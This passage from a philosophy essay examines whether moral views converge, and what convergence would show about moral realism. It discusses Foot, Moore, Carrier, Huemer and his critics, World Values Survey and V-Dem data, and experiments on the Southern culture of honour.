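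Foot's view has a drawback. She can say that the shepherd with the ring acted wrongly when he killed the king, but if he cared only about power, she can't say he had a reason to stop. Swinburne would deny that such a person really believes the killing was wrong, because he thinks a moral belief always brings some desire to act on it. He compares a completely amoral man to a blind man who uses a machine to find out which things other people call "red". But even if Swinburne is right about the shepherd's beliefs, that doesn't give the shepherd a reason to spare the king.

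Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what "morally wrong" has to mean. Arvan cites evidence that ordinary people don't treat every moral claim as objective and are willing to count several different things as morality. This makes it harder to insist that the term requires categorical reasons, though it doesn't show that there are none. Foot later gave up her position and argued that acting well is part of practical rationality. But Railton, and Sterelny and Fraser, can still use her earlier answer, since they never claimed that every agent would have a reason to be moral. It doesn't suit Smith, who wanted to show that every agent does have such a reason.

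### The open question and Moral Twin Earth

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) offers a test for theories that identify moral facts with natural ones. We can't sensibly ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". But if somebody proved that a rule belongs to the best set of rules for cooperation, it would still seem sensible to ask, "Is it right?" Moore thought questions like this show that "good" does not stand for any natural property.

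Many naturalists answer that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People who once wondered whether water was H₂O understood the word "water" but didn't know what water consists of. Similarly, rightness might turn out to be what supports fair cooperation, even if that isn't what the word "rightness" means.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this answer in the early 1990s by adapting an example from Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes isn't H₂O. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean that liquid, so they don't disagree with us about what water is.

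On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to live, but they feel guilt a little more easily than we do and sympathy a little less easily. Suppose our use of "right" ultimately responds to what produces the best results overall, while theirs responds to strict duties to individuals. We say it would be right to sacrifice one fisherman to save five, and they say it would be wrong. If "right" worked like "water", each side would be talking about a different property and they wouldn't be disagreeing. But Horgan and Timmons think the two sides clearly disagree.

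A naturalist could reply that what a moral word refers to depends partly on what people use it for. If both planets use "right" to settle how people with different interests can live together, they may both be referring to whatever does this best, in which case at least one is mistaken about the fisherman. This reply suits cooperation theories particularly well, and it resembles Pettit's argument that the Erewhonians would share our idea of moral desirability. But it works only if there is a single best way of living together. If one set of rules is best for people prone to guilt and another for people prone to sympathy, the word may still refer to different things on the two planets.

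The other main reply is that people on the two planets do mean different things by "right", but still disagree about what to do. They can't both have their way if they have to share a boat with the six fishermen. This explains why the dispute feels real. It also means that, until they work out a common rule, possibly neither side is saying anything false.

### Where the "ought" comes from

A cooperation theorist might ignore these questions about language and say that moral facts are facts about what makes cooperation succeed. Arvan thinks this leads to a dilemma, with which he challenges Luco. On Luco's theory, our capacity for moral judgement evolved to promote everyone's well-being impartially. Arvan objects that this only describes how the capacity evolved, and doesn't yet show that anyone should promote well-being instead of behaving selfishly.

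Arvan sees two ways to get an "ought" from it. The first is that people simply ought to do what their moral capacity evolved for. This would be an irreducible norm, and so the kind of cosmic moral fact Luco was trying to avoid. The second is that promoting everyone's well-being serves people's own ends, given what evolution has made them care about. Arvan suspects that Luco has this second view in mind, which would make his theory a version of enlightened self-interest realism.

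Foot's work suggests a third option. Luco could say that the moral "ought", like the "ought" of etiquette, expresses what a standard requires but doesn't give everyone a reason to comply. Railton says much the same about the knave. Arvan could object that this isn't a real "ought", but he would then be demanding more authority than some naturalists have claimed for morality.

Arvan's own solution also needs a defence. He takes it as obvious that if you want to win at tennis, you ought to hit the ball over the net, but this "ought" needs explaining too. If people simply ought to take the means to their ends, that looks like an irreducible norm. Arvan prefers to reduce it to a plain fact, for instance that players who don't get the ball over the net lose. But if a plain fact about tennis can be an "ought", Luco may wonder why a plain fact about well-being can't be one. Arvan can answer that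 a player who wants to win already cares about the first fact, whereas a selfish person may not care about the second. That is a real difference in motivation, but a critic such as Joyce would say it leaves out what makes an "ought" moral.

### Whether God would help

William Lane Craig, a philosopher and Christian apologist, argues that if there is no God, there are no objective moral values or duties. In his view, evolution and society might still give us rules that help us get along, but those rules would have no real authority over someone who chose to ignore them. Carrier reports that Mark Linville bases morality on human dignity, and that dignity on humans being made in God's image. Johnson (2025), in *How the Trinitarian God of Christianity Provides the Best Explanation for Objective Morality*, argues for a specifically Christian version of the claim.

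These theists are right that rules based on mutual advantage don't reliably protect people who have nothing to offer, whereas the dignity Linville describes belongs to everyone, however weak. An all-seeing God could also solve the problem of the shepherd's ring, since the shepherd could never count on escaping punishment.

But a threat of punishment gives the shepherd a selfish reason, and Carrier points out that theists who appeal to heaven and hell, or to sin's damage to the soul, rely on self-interest as much as any egoist. Theists who don't appeal to self-interest need another reason why God's wishes should matter to us. Swinburne's reason is that people ought to respect the conditions on a gift, but he doesn't think God created this principle. Linville likewise has to explain why resembling God gives anyone dignity. Carrier calls Linville's argument circular because it assumes that God's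 image is valuable.

Craig would say that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and he is surely right. He borrows a comparison from William Alston, who likened God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. Nobody asked whether the bar was really a metre long, because it was the standard, and God's nature might be the standard of goodness in the same way. But a bar of another length would have served just as well, and nobody thinks a cruel God would have. Craig can reply that God couldn't have been cruel, just as a convergence theorist can say that ideal agents couldn't have approved of drowning children. In both cases, though, the standard seems good because of what it would never allow.

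If explanations can stop at God's love, they might also stop at the moral truths themselves. *Ethics and Theism* (2025) defends this alternative by comparing basic moral truths to 2 + 2 = 4, which doesn't need God to make it true. Kantians look elsewhere for authority. According to *A Kantian Approach to Objective Morality and God's Existence* (2025), Kant rejected every external source of moral authority. So even if cooperation can't give moral rules the authority they need, it doesn't follow that God must.

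### Carrier's argument from rational agency

Carrier thinks that God *couldn't* be the source of morality, because moral facts exist in every possible universe that contains rational agents. His argument has two premises:

1. Moral facts are the imperatives that override all others.
2. For any rational agent, some hypothetical imperatives override all others.

It follows that there are moral facts for any rational agent. Carrier defends the first premise by saying it makes no sense to call something your moral duty if, all things considered, you ought to do something else. He defends the second by arguing that categorical imperatives are hypothetical ones. Even Kant, he says, had to offer people a motive for obeying them, namely a greater sense of their own worth. And every rational agent has at least the goal of being rational, which leads to other goals, such as finding out what is worth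 wanting.

Carrier thinks the details of morality vary with the physics of each world. If people who died by violence always came back to life healthier than before, killing them would not be immoral. But he expects some general principles, such as avoiding unnecessary harm, to hold everywhere.

The argument may well be valid, but it establishes less than its title suggests. Every rational agent may have an overriding imperative without all of them having the same one, just as every villager may have a favourite fish without all of them sharing a favourite. In reply to a reader of his blog, Carrier accepts that the argument would still hold if moral facts differed for every individual. Street's ideally coherent Caligula would then have his own moral facts, and one could be that he ought to torture people.

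The first of Carrier's two arguments for a kinder result is that people who become the sort of person they hate will end up hating themselves. This is a good warning for most of us, and Carrier cites research finding that psychopaths are discontented. But Caligula admires cruelty in himself and in others, so he has no reason to hate himself.

The other argument comes from game theory. Carrier says that computer models favour the same strategy in all possible social systems: start by cooperating, punish cheats, forgive them sometimes, and give up on the persistent ones. That claim is too strong. Suppose the market village faces a partner who plays this way at the lake, with only a 30 percent chance of another year together. Using the same scores as before, the village can expect a total of about 4.3 if it always keeps the closed season and at least 5.4 if it always fishes. The strategy also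 gives no one a reason to be kind to creatures who can't retaliate.

Carrier also allows that two kinds of rational creature might be unable to live together on any terms. He says total war would then be the only rational response, though he expects such cases to be extremely rare. In such a case, each side's highest imperative would be to destroy the other, and by his first premise both imperatives would be moral facts.

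Moore's question applies here too. After working out what would satisfy him most, Caligula can still ask whether it is right. Carrier would say that Caligula has already answered that question, and that even if Ayn Rand's ethics of selfishness turned out to be correct, our dislike of it would be irrelevant. Craig would say that Carrier has stopped talking about morality. Craig has a good case here, because a premise that turns any overriding goal into a moral one leaves out most of what people mean by "moral".

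Both atheists and theists can hold that moral facts are true in all possible worlds. Swinburne, a theist, thinks that the most fundamental moral principles hold in every world because their exceptions are built in. For instance, genocide might be wrong except where it was the only way to save most other humans from a deadly disease. Other philosophers disagree. *Moral Contingentism* (Cannon 2025) surveys theories on which even the fundamental ethical facts are true in some worlds and not in others.

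### What counts as realism

All the main convergence views can meet Sayre-McCord's minimal definition of realism if their other claims hold up. They differ more on stricter definitions.

| What makes moral claims true | Independent of everyone's stances? | One answer for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| What fully rational agents would all want | No | Yes, if they would agree |
| What serves each agent's own ends | No | Only where those ends lead to the same rules |
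| What everyone's interests favour, counted equally | Arguably | Perhaps, but the standard is vague |
| What belongs to a good package of cooperative norms | Arguably | Only for norms that all good packages share |

Carrier's theory belongs in the second row with Arvan's. A fact can be objective in the sense that it holds whether or not the agent knows it, and still depend on what the agent wants. None of the four theories is robust realism. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes Enoch's reasons to prevent pain as a further feature of the world that alien scientists could miss even if the rest of their science were complete, and no convergence theorist needs such a feature.

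Some critics ask for "moral realism worthy of the name", meaning a view that would make a difference to how people should live. Irreducible moral reasons would qualify. So would a single, detailed account of what is good for people and what it means to help everyone impartially, if nearly all careful thinkers would accept it after reflecting in ideal conditions. The account would have to settle questions such as which beings count and whether it is good to create new happy people. Convergence is a test of such an account, not its foundation, and it matters mainly to those who already want to do good for others.

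Railton's theory doesn't pass as it stands, because he deliberately left open which of several things "counting everyone's interests equally" means. Sterelny and Fraser expect more than one good package of norms. Every good package may contain rules against murder and fraud, but those rules fall well short of a complete account of what is good. Gauthier's bargainers agree on terms of cooperation without agreeing on what is worth having. Smith's original theory predicted enough agreement to pass, but he no longer thinks he showed that rational agents would reach it.

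## Have moral views converged over history, and why?

When Smith first predicted that rational people would agree about morality, he took encouragement from history. People had once disagreed just as stubbornly about slavery and women's rights, and he thought moral argument had helped to settle those disputes. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, built a full argument for robust realism on the same sort of evidence. He thinks societies around the world have been converging on liberal values for centuries, and that the best explanation is that these values are correct.

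### The argument from moral progress

Liberals, in Huemer's broad sense, recognise the moral equality of persons, respect the dignity of the individual, and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal of this kind, but he thinks that illiberal views dominated most of history. He cites changes such as these:

- **Killing.** Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. As late as 1804, the vice president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks.
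- **Torture and execution.** Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and investigators tortured suspected witches until they named other witches. Over the past four hundred years, all of Europe and most of the world have abolished torture.
- **Slavery.** Aristotle thought that capturing slaves could be a just form of hunting. Every country has now outlawed slavery, in most cases within the past two hundred years.
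- **Votes.** In 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards. When Huemer wrote, about half were, and women had been getting the vote since around 1920.

He also cites the end of the European empires. He thinks Britain could have held on to India by force but had too much of a conscience to do it, whereas Genghis Khan would have had Gandhi executed.

Huemer argues that natural selection can't explain these changes. If liberal values had always helped people to reproduce, they should have taken over long before recorded history. If they never helped, evolution may explain why our ancestors were illiberal, but that only makes illiberal values look less trustworthy. If they began to help recently, views changed much too fast for natural selection to be the cause. Racial segregation was law in parts of the United States until the 1960s, and there is no reason to think racists began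 having fewer children then.

Culture can change quickly enough to explain the shift in moral views, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, for example, but separate causes would be needed to explain why torture became less acceptable and war less glorious. He thinks it would be a large coincidence if unrelated causes all favoured equal respect for persons. He also points out that evolution and culture both tend to make people favour their own group, so people seem to have reached the belief that everyone is equal by overcoming their biases.

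Huemer's own explanation is that human reason can recognise some moral truths, as it can some mathematical ones, but only with difficulty. At any time a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and recognise slightly more of these truths. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, whose oaths he thought worthless. Once people had accepted Locke's view, a later generation could extend tolerance to atheists. Huemer expects reformers to win in the long run, because they usually reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders.

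On this account, abolition was likely because slavery is unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe to be unjust. The injustice itself didn't cause anyone to act. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which requires reformers to be right as well as persuasive. Intelligence and influence don't guarantee that they are right. Huemer's own examples of illiberal opinion include Aristotle's defense of slavery and Nietzsche's and Zola's praise of war.

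### Shared causes instead of shared insight

The blogger Scott Alexander replied with a dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015). One speaker observes that important people in France, China and Nigeria now all wear ties, and asks whether ties are the objectively correct fashion. Ties spread from one part of the world to the others, and so did parliaments. Britain's parliament, for example, strongly influenced India's.

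Her better example is that clothing has become plainer. Louis XIV wore a huge wig, fur robes and red heels set with diamonds, and the Yongle Emperor of China would have dressed just as richly in his own style. De Gaulle and Mao dressed far more simply. This trend is also long and consistent, and it affected civilisations on opposite sides of the world and nearly every item of clothing. Once industry made ornate clothing cheap, wearing it no longer showed that a person was rich. Nobody explains the trend by saying that people discovered a truth about clothes.

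Scott Alexander thinks growing wealth has changed moral values too. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says richer nations hold more of the values Huemer has in mind, and that nations adopt more of them as they get richer. If so, growing wealth caused many of the changes, and there is much less coincidence to explain. Huemer had objected that aristocrats were rich and secure but hardly liberal. But Hanson's claim is about the wealth of whole societies, and he says that within a nation, people with these values are no richer than the rest.

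Wealth might change moral views partly by removing temptation. Scott Alexander observes that slavery's defenders in the United States lived where cotton would grow, while its opponents mostly lived where it wouldn't. He expects people to quickly come to respect animal rights once they can buy lab-grown meat. He also asks what Huemer would have concluded in 1750, when Europeans had been colonising other continents for about three hundred years and showed no sign of stopping.

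The dialogue ends with a partial concession that concern about harm may always have been the value that would prevail if nothing interfered, and that less may interfere with it in modern life than ever before. A convergence theorist could welcome this, because it describes what people come to value when fear and need stop distorting their judgement.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues in more detail that antirealism fits the history better than Huemer's realism does. "Antirealism" here means any view that denies mind-independent moral truths, including constructivism, and so includes several of the convergence theories.

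Hopster answers the charge of coincidence by showing that the changes were connected. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries influenced one another too. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, soon after a war in which they had seen what a violent, racist regime could do. Similarly, if nine of the ten jewellers had copied the first one's report on the diamond, their agreement would have added little to the evidence from his report.

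Societies also came to face similar problems. Industry and global trade brought people of different ethnicities into regular contact and made it possible to replace slave labour with wage labour. If moral norms help people cooperate, societies with similar problems will often adopt similar norms.

Huemer can ask how people came to see that there is no important moral difference between their own tribe and others, if not by intuition. Hopster answers that people try to be consistent. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one of them. Consistency doesn't determine which she will do, and Hopster accepts that the search for it has sometimes led societies to care about fewer people. Other things, such as the lessons of a war, have to determine the direction of change.

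According to historical research that Hopster cites, people were disputing the morality of slavery well before the abolitionists made much headway, and the campaign succeeded only when wage labour offered a competitive alternative. If recognising a moral truth had been the main cause, success should have come sooner. Hopster adds that most reforms came from groups demanding what they were due, and few from experts who had solved a moral puzzle. A realist can reply that people often know something is wrong long before they are willing to give it up. That is true, but then economic change explains the timing, and moral truth plays a smaller part than Huemer gave it.

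Sterelny and Fraser could accept nearly everything in this account. On their view, if people adopted liberal norms because those norms solved problems of cooperation, then people adopted them partly because the norms were true.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a single story that begins long before Huemer's trends.

1. Early human groups were probably much like those of chimpanzees, in which a dominant male rules by force. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, foragers overthrew these males and kept anyone else from taking their place. All the nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed refuse to let one man give orders to another, and they require hunters to share their meat.
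2. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and could feed far more people. Large groups can't make every decision together, so hierarchies returned. Farming societies with armies then destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them, whether or not most people preferred to live that way.
3. People at the bottom of these hierarchies disliked being abused and resisted when they had the chance. A dozen foragers can deal with a bully, but an army is much harder to resist, so progress was slow.
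4. As societies grew richer and better policed, people saw less violence and became more sensitive to it. They also found it easier to empathise with others, which led them to support still more liberal norms.
5. Self-interest and empathy explain the trend without any help from independent moral truths. Empathy evolved because it led people to help relatives and those who would help them in return.

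Cofnas admits that hardly any theory about the distant past is free of controversy, and the evidence for the early egalitarians comes mainly from twentieth-century anthropological studies of foragers. But if he is right, the spread of liberalism has been a return to an older way of life, though only a partial one, because foragers seldom extended these norms to outsiders. In the studies he cites, between 8 and 59 percent of men died in warfare, depending on the society.

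The story also explains the belief in equality differently. Huemer thought that bias would lead people to reject it, but the belief serves the interests of those at the bottom of a hierarchy. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal while many of them kept slaves. If they had discovered a truth about human equality, Cofnas asks, why didn't they see that it applied to the slaves? He thinks they wanted better treatment for themselves, and that their success encouraged other groups to demand the same. Empathy helped where the oppressed were weak. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for slaves, and it became the second best-selling book of the nineteenth century, after the Bible.

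Liberal values have spread much further within societies than between them, as one would expect if people mainly extend equality to those who can demand it or whom they know. The United States spends less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid, yet in a 2017 survey that Cofnas cites, 57 percent of likely voters thought this was too much and only 6 percent thought it was too little. Huemer could say that the equality of foreigners is a truth most people have yet to accept, just as Locke had yet to accept that atheists should be tolerated. Growing concern for animals is harder to explain by self-interest, since animals can't demand anything, so Cofnas has to explain it by empathy alone.

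Cofnas argues that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism, because realists and antirealists can both predict it. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism. Arvan thinks Cofnas's argument removes Huemer's support for robust realism but gives some support to enlightened self-interest realism, because that view predicts the history Cofnas describes.

Different theorists in this tradition give different reasons why self-interest should lead to liberal values, and Arvan treats each as a prediction that history could confirm or disconfirm:

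- In Gauthier's theory, people compete for scarce goods, and trade gives them more but also produces costs that markets don't correct, such as pollution. They need a joint plan for dealing with these costs, and others will freely accept only a plan that treats them fairly.
- In Arvan's own theory, the uncertainty of the future makes prudent people averse to the risks of wrongdoing, because those who steal, lie or kill often come to grief. They end up balancing their own interests fairly against those of others.
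- In Vanderschraaf's theory, people who learn from repeated bargaining tend to settle near equal gains.

These mechanisms should produce different historical patterns. For example, fairness should spread as markets draw people into common problems if Gauthier is right, and where the same parties keep bargaining if Vanderschraaf is right. Arvan leaves the question of which mechanisms operated to further research.

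An antirealist can accept all three, however. Cofnas could add scarcity, risk and bargaining to his list of causes and say that none of them involves a moral truth. Arvan answers that these causes do track moral truths if moral truths are facts about what serves people's ends. He compares the evidence of history to observations of objects obeying the law of gravitation, each of which helps to confirm the law. But someone who rejects that law has to predict that objects will move differently, whereas an error theorist who shares Arvan's view of human psychology predicts the same history as he does. History could therefore confirm that fairness serves people's ends, but Arvan and the error theorist would still disagree about whether this is a *moral* truth, which is the question on which Arvan challenged Luco.

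### Agreement from the wrong causes

When people argue about a moral question and then agree, something other than the arguments may have changed their minds. Hassan describes ways this can happen. Some speakers win people over with their rhetoric or their looks. In one study, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer if it came from an attractive woman. People also conform. In an experiment from the 1930s, people watched a spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. Their first reports of the movement differed widely, but their answers became more similar once they had to give them in front of the group.

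Pressure can have the same effect over generations. Early Islamic states protected their non-Muslim subjects but charged them a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert. Tenth-century Danish nobles could see that Christians were rich and that converting would help them stay independent of the Germans. Their descendants may have sincerely believed in the religion that the nobles had found it convenient to accept.

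Huemer argued that antirealists who count moral disagreement as evidence against realism must also count agreement as evidence for it. Hassan disagrees, arguing that agreement supports realism only if people reached it for the right reasons. Realists therefore need historical evidence that moral views converged mainly through facts and logic rather than fear, force or fashion. Scientists conform too, but Hassan thinks they share methods for settling disputes, while people who disagree about morality often don't.

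Theorists who think that agreement *makes* moral claims true also need such a history if they want to use actual agreements as examples, because they can't count agreement reached under threat.

In *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, Leffler (2023) turns worries of this sort into the "contingentist" challenge, a general argument against robust realism. Leffler assumes that there has been moral progress and that we have some moral knowledge. The argument concerns "contingent" influences, which don't reliably lead people towards moral truths as robust realists understand them. Group loyalty is one example, and reasoning can be another, since people can reason consistently from bad values.

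Moral attitudes have changed so much in recent times that contingent influences must have shaped a good many of them. If these influences have no connection with independent moral facts, our beliefs could match the facts only by luck. If there is a connection, the realist has to explain it. Leffler thinks the explanation will be a poor one because it will involve facts that cause nothing and a special power of intuiting them, neither of which social scientists use to explain anything else. By contrast, we know roughly how trade might make countries more peaceful by leading them to think better of one another, and we could look for places where this should have happened.

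Huemer answers part of this by arguing that numbers don't cause anything either, yet mathematicians know a great deal about them, so facts without causal powers are no special problem for morality. This suggests that we can know such facts, but it doesn't make moral intuition a good explanation of why Britain or Brazil abolished slavery when it did.

Leffler's argument doesn't count against most convergence theories. A naturalist or a constructivist can say that slavery ended partly because it was bad, so long as its badness consists in something that can affect people, such as the misery and resentment of slaves. Railton and Luco proposed explanations like this. Leffler thinks such views are better able to explain moral progress than robust realism is, but doesn't try to choose between them.

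### Are liberal values still spreading?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that moral views have been converging. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this for recent decades, using seven rounds of the World Values Survey with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how far apart these averages were in each round.

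Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gaps grew fastest on what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The spread between countries grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 94 percent on prostitution and by 61 percent on euthanasia.

| Question | Countries | Earlier answers | Later answers | Change in the gap |
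|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in children? (share who named it) | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

Countries can move apart even while all of them become more liberal. People in Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canadians changed faster. But on obedience, Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average answers became steadily more emancipative in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Most of the divergence happened in the earlier survey rounds. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades,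 values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move further apart in the 2010s. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike.

Welzel's own results are more encouraging for Huemer. According to the review *Cultures and Persons* (2019), he found emancipative values rising in almost every nation he sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. He had to estimate some of the earlier figures. These unequal rates would explain how values could become more liberal on average while the gaps between countries grew.

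These results challenge a simple version of Hanson's explanation. Income per head in Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020, yet the two societies' values moved apart. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that growing wealth may have led Western countries to embrace emancipative values and some other countries to reaffirm their own traditions, but they haven't shown that wealth caused either change.

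The results also count against Huemer's claim that the trend affects virtually every country, but only to a limited extent. None of the seven questions with the greatest divergence is about slavery, torture or war, and a society can reject all three and still disapprove of divorce. Jackson and Medvedev warn that a different set of questions might give different results. Forty years is also a short time compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind.

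Agreement may also be weakening inside some countries. Algan and Chatain (2026), in *Le schisme intérieur*, used the same seven rounds to compare Western Europe, North America, and Central and Eastern Europe, and found that Western societies were becoming more divided internally. Jackson and Medvedev, who studied more countries, found that internal disagreement grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend. The next worldwide figures will come from the eighth round of the World Values Survey, which began in January 2024 and was due to run through 2026.

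Figures on democracy are more recent and less encouraging. The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate how countries are governed. In its *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) find that the average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995. When countries are weighted by population, the average is back to its 1978 level. At the end of 2025, there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, although some countries were too close to the line to classify with confidence.

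| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Share of people living in democracies | 50% | 26% |
| Share of people living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

Two of Huemer's examples of progress are therefore reversing. He wrote in 2016 that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe. He also counted the abolition of torture as progress, but Nord and colleagues find that torture became substantially worse in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. Over a longer period, the gains in democracy are still large, since there were only 36 democracies fifty years ago.

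Liberal values are no longer spreading in the general way Huemer described. Slavery is still illegal everywhere, and attitudes to divorce and homosexuality had become more liberal in much of the world by 2022. But democracy and free speech are declining, and acceptance of personal freedom has grown much more in some regions than in others. The figures on democracy measure what governments do, and people may still want a free press after their government has censored it. Huemer can't rely much on this distinction, though, because he used the spread of democracy as evidence that people's values had changed.

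A decade or two of decline doesn't refute a trend that has lasted for centuries, but it is harder to explain on Huemer's account than on Cofnas's. Huemer attributes the spread of liberal values to reformers having the better arguments, and those arguments are as good now as they were in 2005. Cofnas attributes it to ordinary people becoming strong enough to insist on better treatment, and a government that gains control of the courts and the press can reverse some of that improvement.

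## Do disagreements between cultures and between experts count against convergence?

Australians and Pakistanis gave different answers about divorce in the World Values Survey, but nobody knows whether they would still disagree if all of them knew the facts and reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls disagreements "radical" if they would survive in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for, and says these are the most troublesome for realists. Radical disagreements are even more troublesome for someone who thinks moral truth is whatever ideal agents would agree on, because ideal agents would not converge on divorce if two people could be informed, careful and impartial and still disagree about it.

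Since nobody can observe ideal conditions, the philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich proposed an indirect test. They look for actual disagreements and ask whether ignorance, self-interest or bad reasoning could explain them. If many disagreements have no such explanation, we should doubt that better conditions would remove them. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) examines two of their main examples, one about insults and one about framing an innocent man.

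### Honour in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argue that many white southerners in the United States belong to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult with violence or lose his standing. They trace it to herders from the fringes of Britain who settled in the South. Thieves could drive off a herd, and where there was no effective sheriff, a man's best protection was a reputation for hitting back. Herding has mostly disappeared and the region now has police, but Nisbett and Cohen think the norm persists.

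In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues report three experiments with white male University of Michigan students from the North and the South. An assistant bumped some of the students with his shoulder in a narrow corridor and called each one an "asshole". The others walked through undisturbed.

In one experiment, 83 students then finished a story about a man who tries to kiss another man's fiancée. In another, the researchers measured hormones in the saliva of 173 students before and after the walk.

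| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Rise in cortisol, a stress hormone | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds walked straight towards each student, with room for only one of them to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted usually stepped aside when he was about 108 inches away, but those who had been insulted waited until he was about 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

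In some of the other tests, insulted southerners saw no extra hostility in photographs of faces or in ambiguous stories, and they didn't volunteer for stronger electric shocks. The students were well-off young men, and the southerners among them had left the South to study. Cohen and colleagues suspect that regional differences would have been larger in more typical samples.

These experiments show how men feel and behave after an insult, not what they think is right. A man can be furious and still believe it would be wrong to hit anyone. Surveys come closer to measuring moral judgement. White southern men were no more likely than other white men to endorse violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of a man punching a drunk stranger who had bumped into him and his wife.

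Nisbett and Cohen also wrote to hundreds of employers, posing as a 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters, he said he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In others, he said he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports that western companies were also more understanding about the killing than northern ones.

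Doris, Stich and their co-authors defend their use of this evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. They don't think partiality explains the difference, because southerners seem willing to apply the same standard to everybody. One southern employer told the applicant that anyone could have been in his situation. Northerners and southerners also agree on the relevant facts, such as that the man in the bar delivered an insult. And to call either side irrational, we would need evidence of faulty thinking besides the disputed view itself. If northern and southern Americans wouldn't converge, Doris and his co-authors see little hope that peoples with less in common would.

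Critics doubt that the two sides really disagree. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think southerners also disapprove of violence after an insult, but less strongly. Brian Leiter suggests, among other things, that they may be readier to forgive it. This is a good objection to the letter study, since an employer can feel sorry for a man who killed someone without thinking the killing was right. It is less convincing against the surveys, in which some southerners criticised men for *failing* to fight.

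Fraser and Hauser prefer an example from Chiapas in Mexico. Rural Maya there judged causing a harm to be no worse than letting it happen, whereas urban Maya nearby and Western internet users judged it worse. A later study of ten societies found that people in some of them, including both Western ones, judged intentional acts very differently from unintentional ones, while in others intention made little or no difference. These disagreements may be more fundamental than the one about insults because they concern principles that apply to nearly every kind of harm.

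Convergence theorists such as Sterelny and Fraser could also reply that the honour code belonged to a good package of norms when herders had no police, but is now a relic. Fully informed southerners would then know that it no longer serves its purpose. This reply doesn't help Smith, whose theory requires rational agents to share their basic desires. A southerner who values honour for its own sake may know exactly how many deaths the code causes and still prefer death to dishonour.

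### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias (2008) also used a study of a well-known thought experiment. In it, someone has committed a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The townspeople will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish somebody at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

Researchers asked Chinese students and American students of European descent whether the authorities had done the right thing. The Americans tended to say no, while the Chinese students tended to say yes and to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused pain. Doris and Plakias concluded that the groups disagreed about morality, not the facts. They also saw no sign of partiality,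 since nobody in either group had a stake in an imaginary town.

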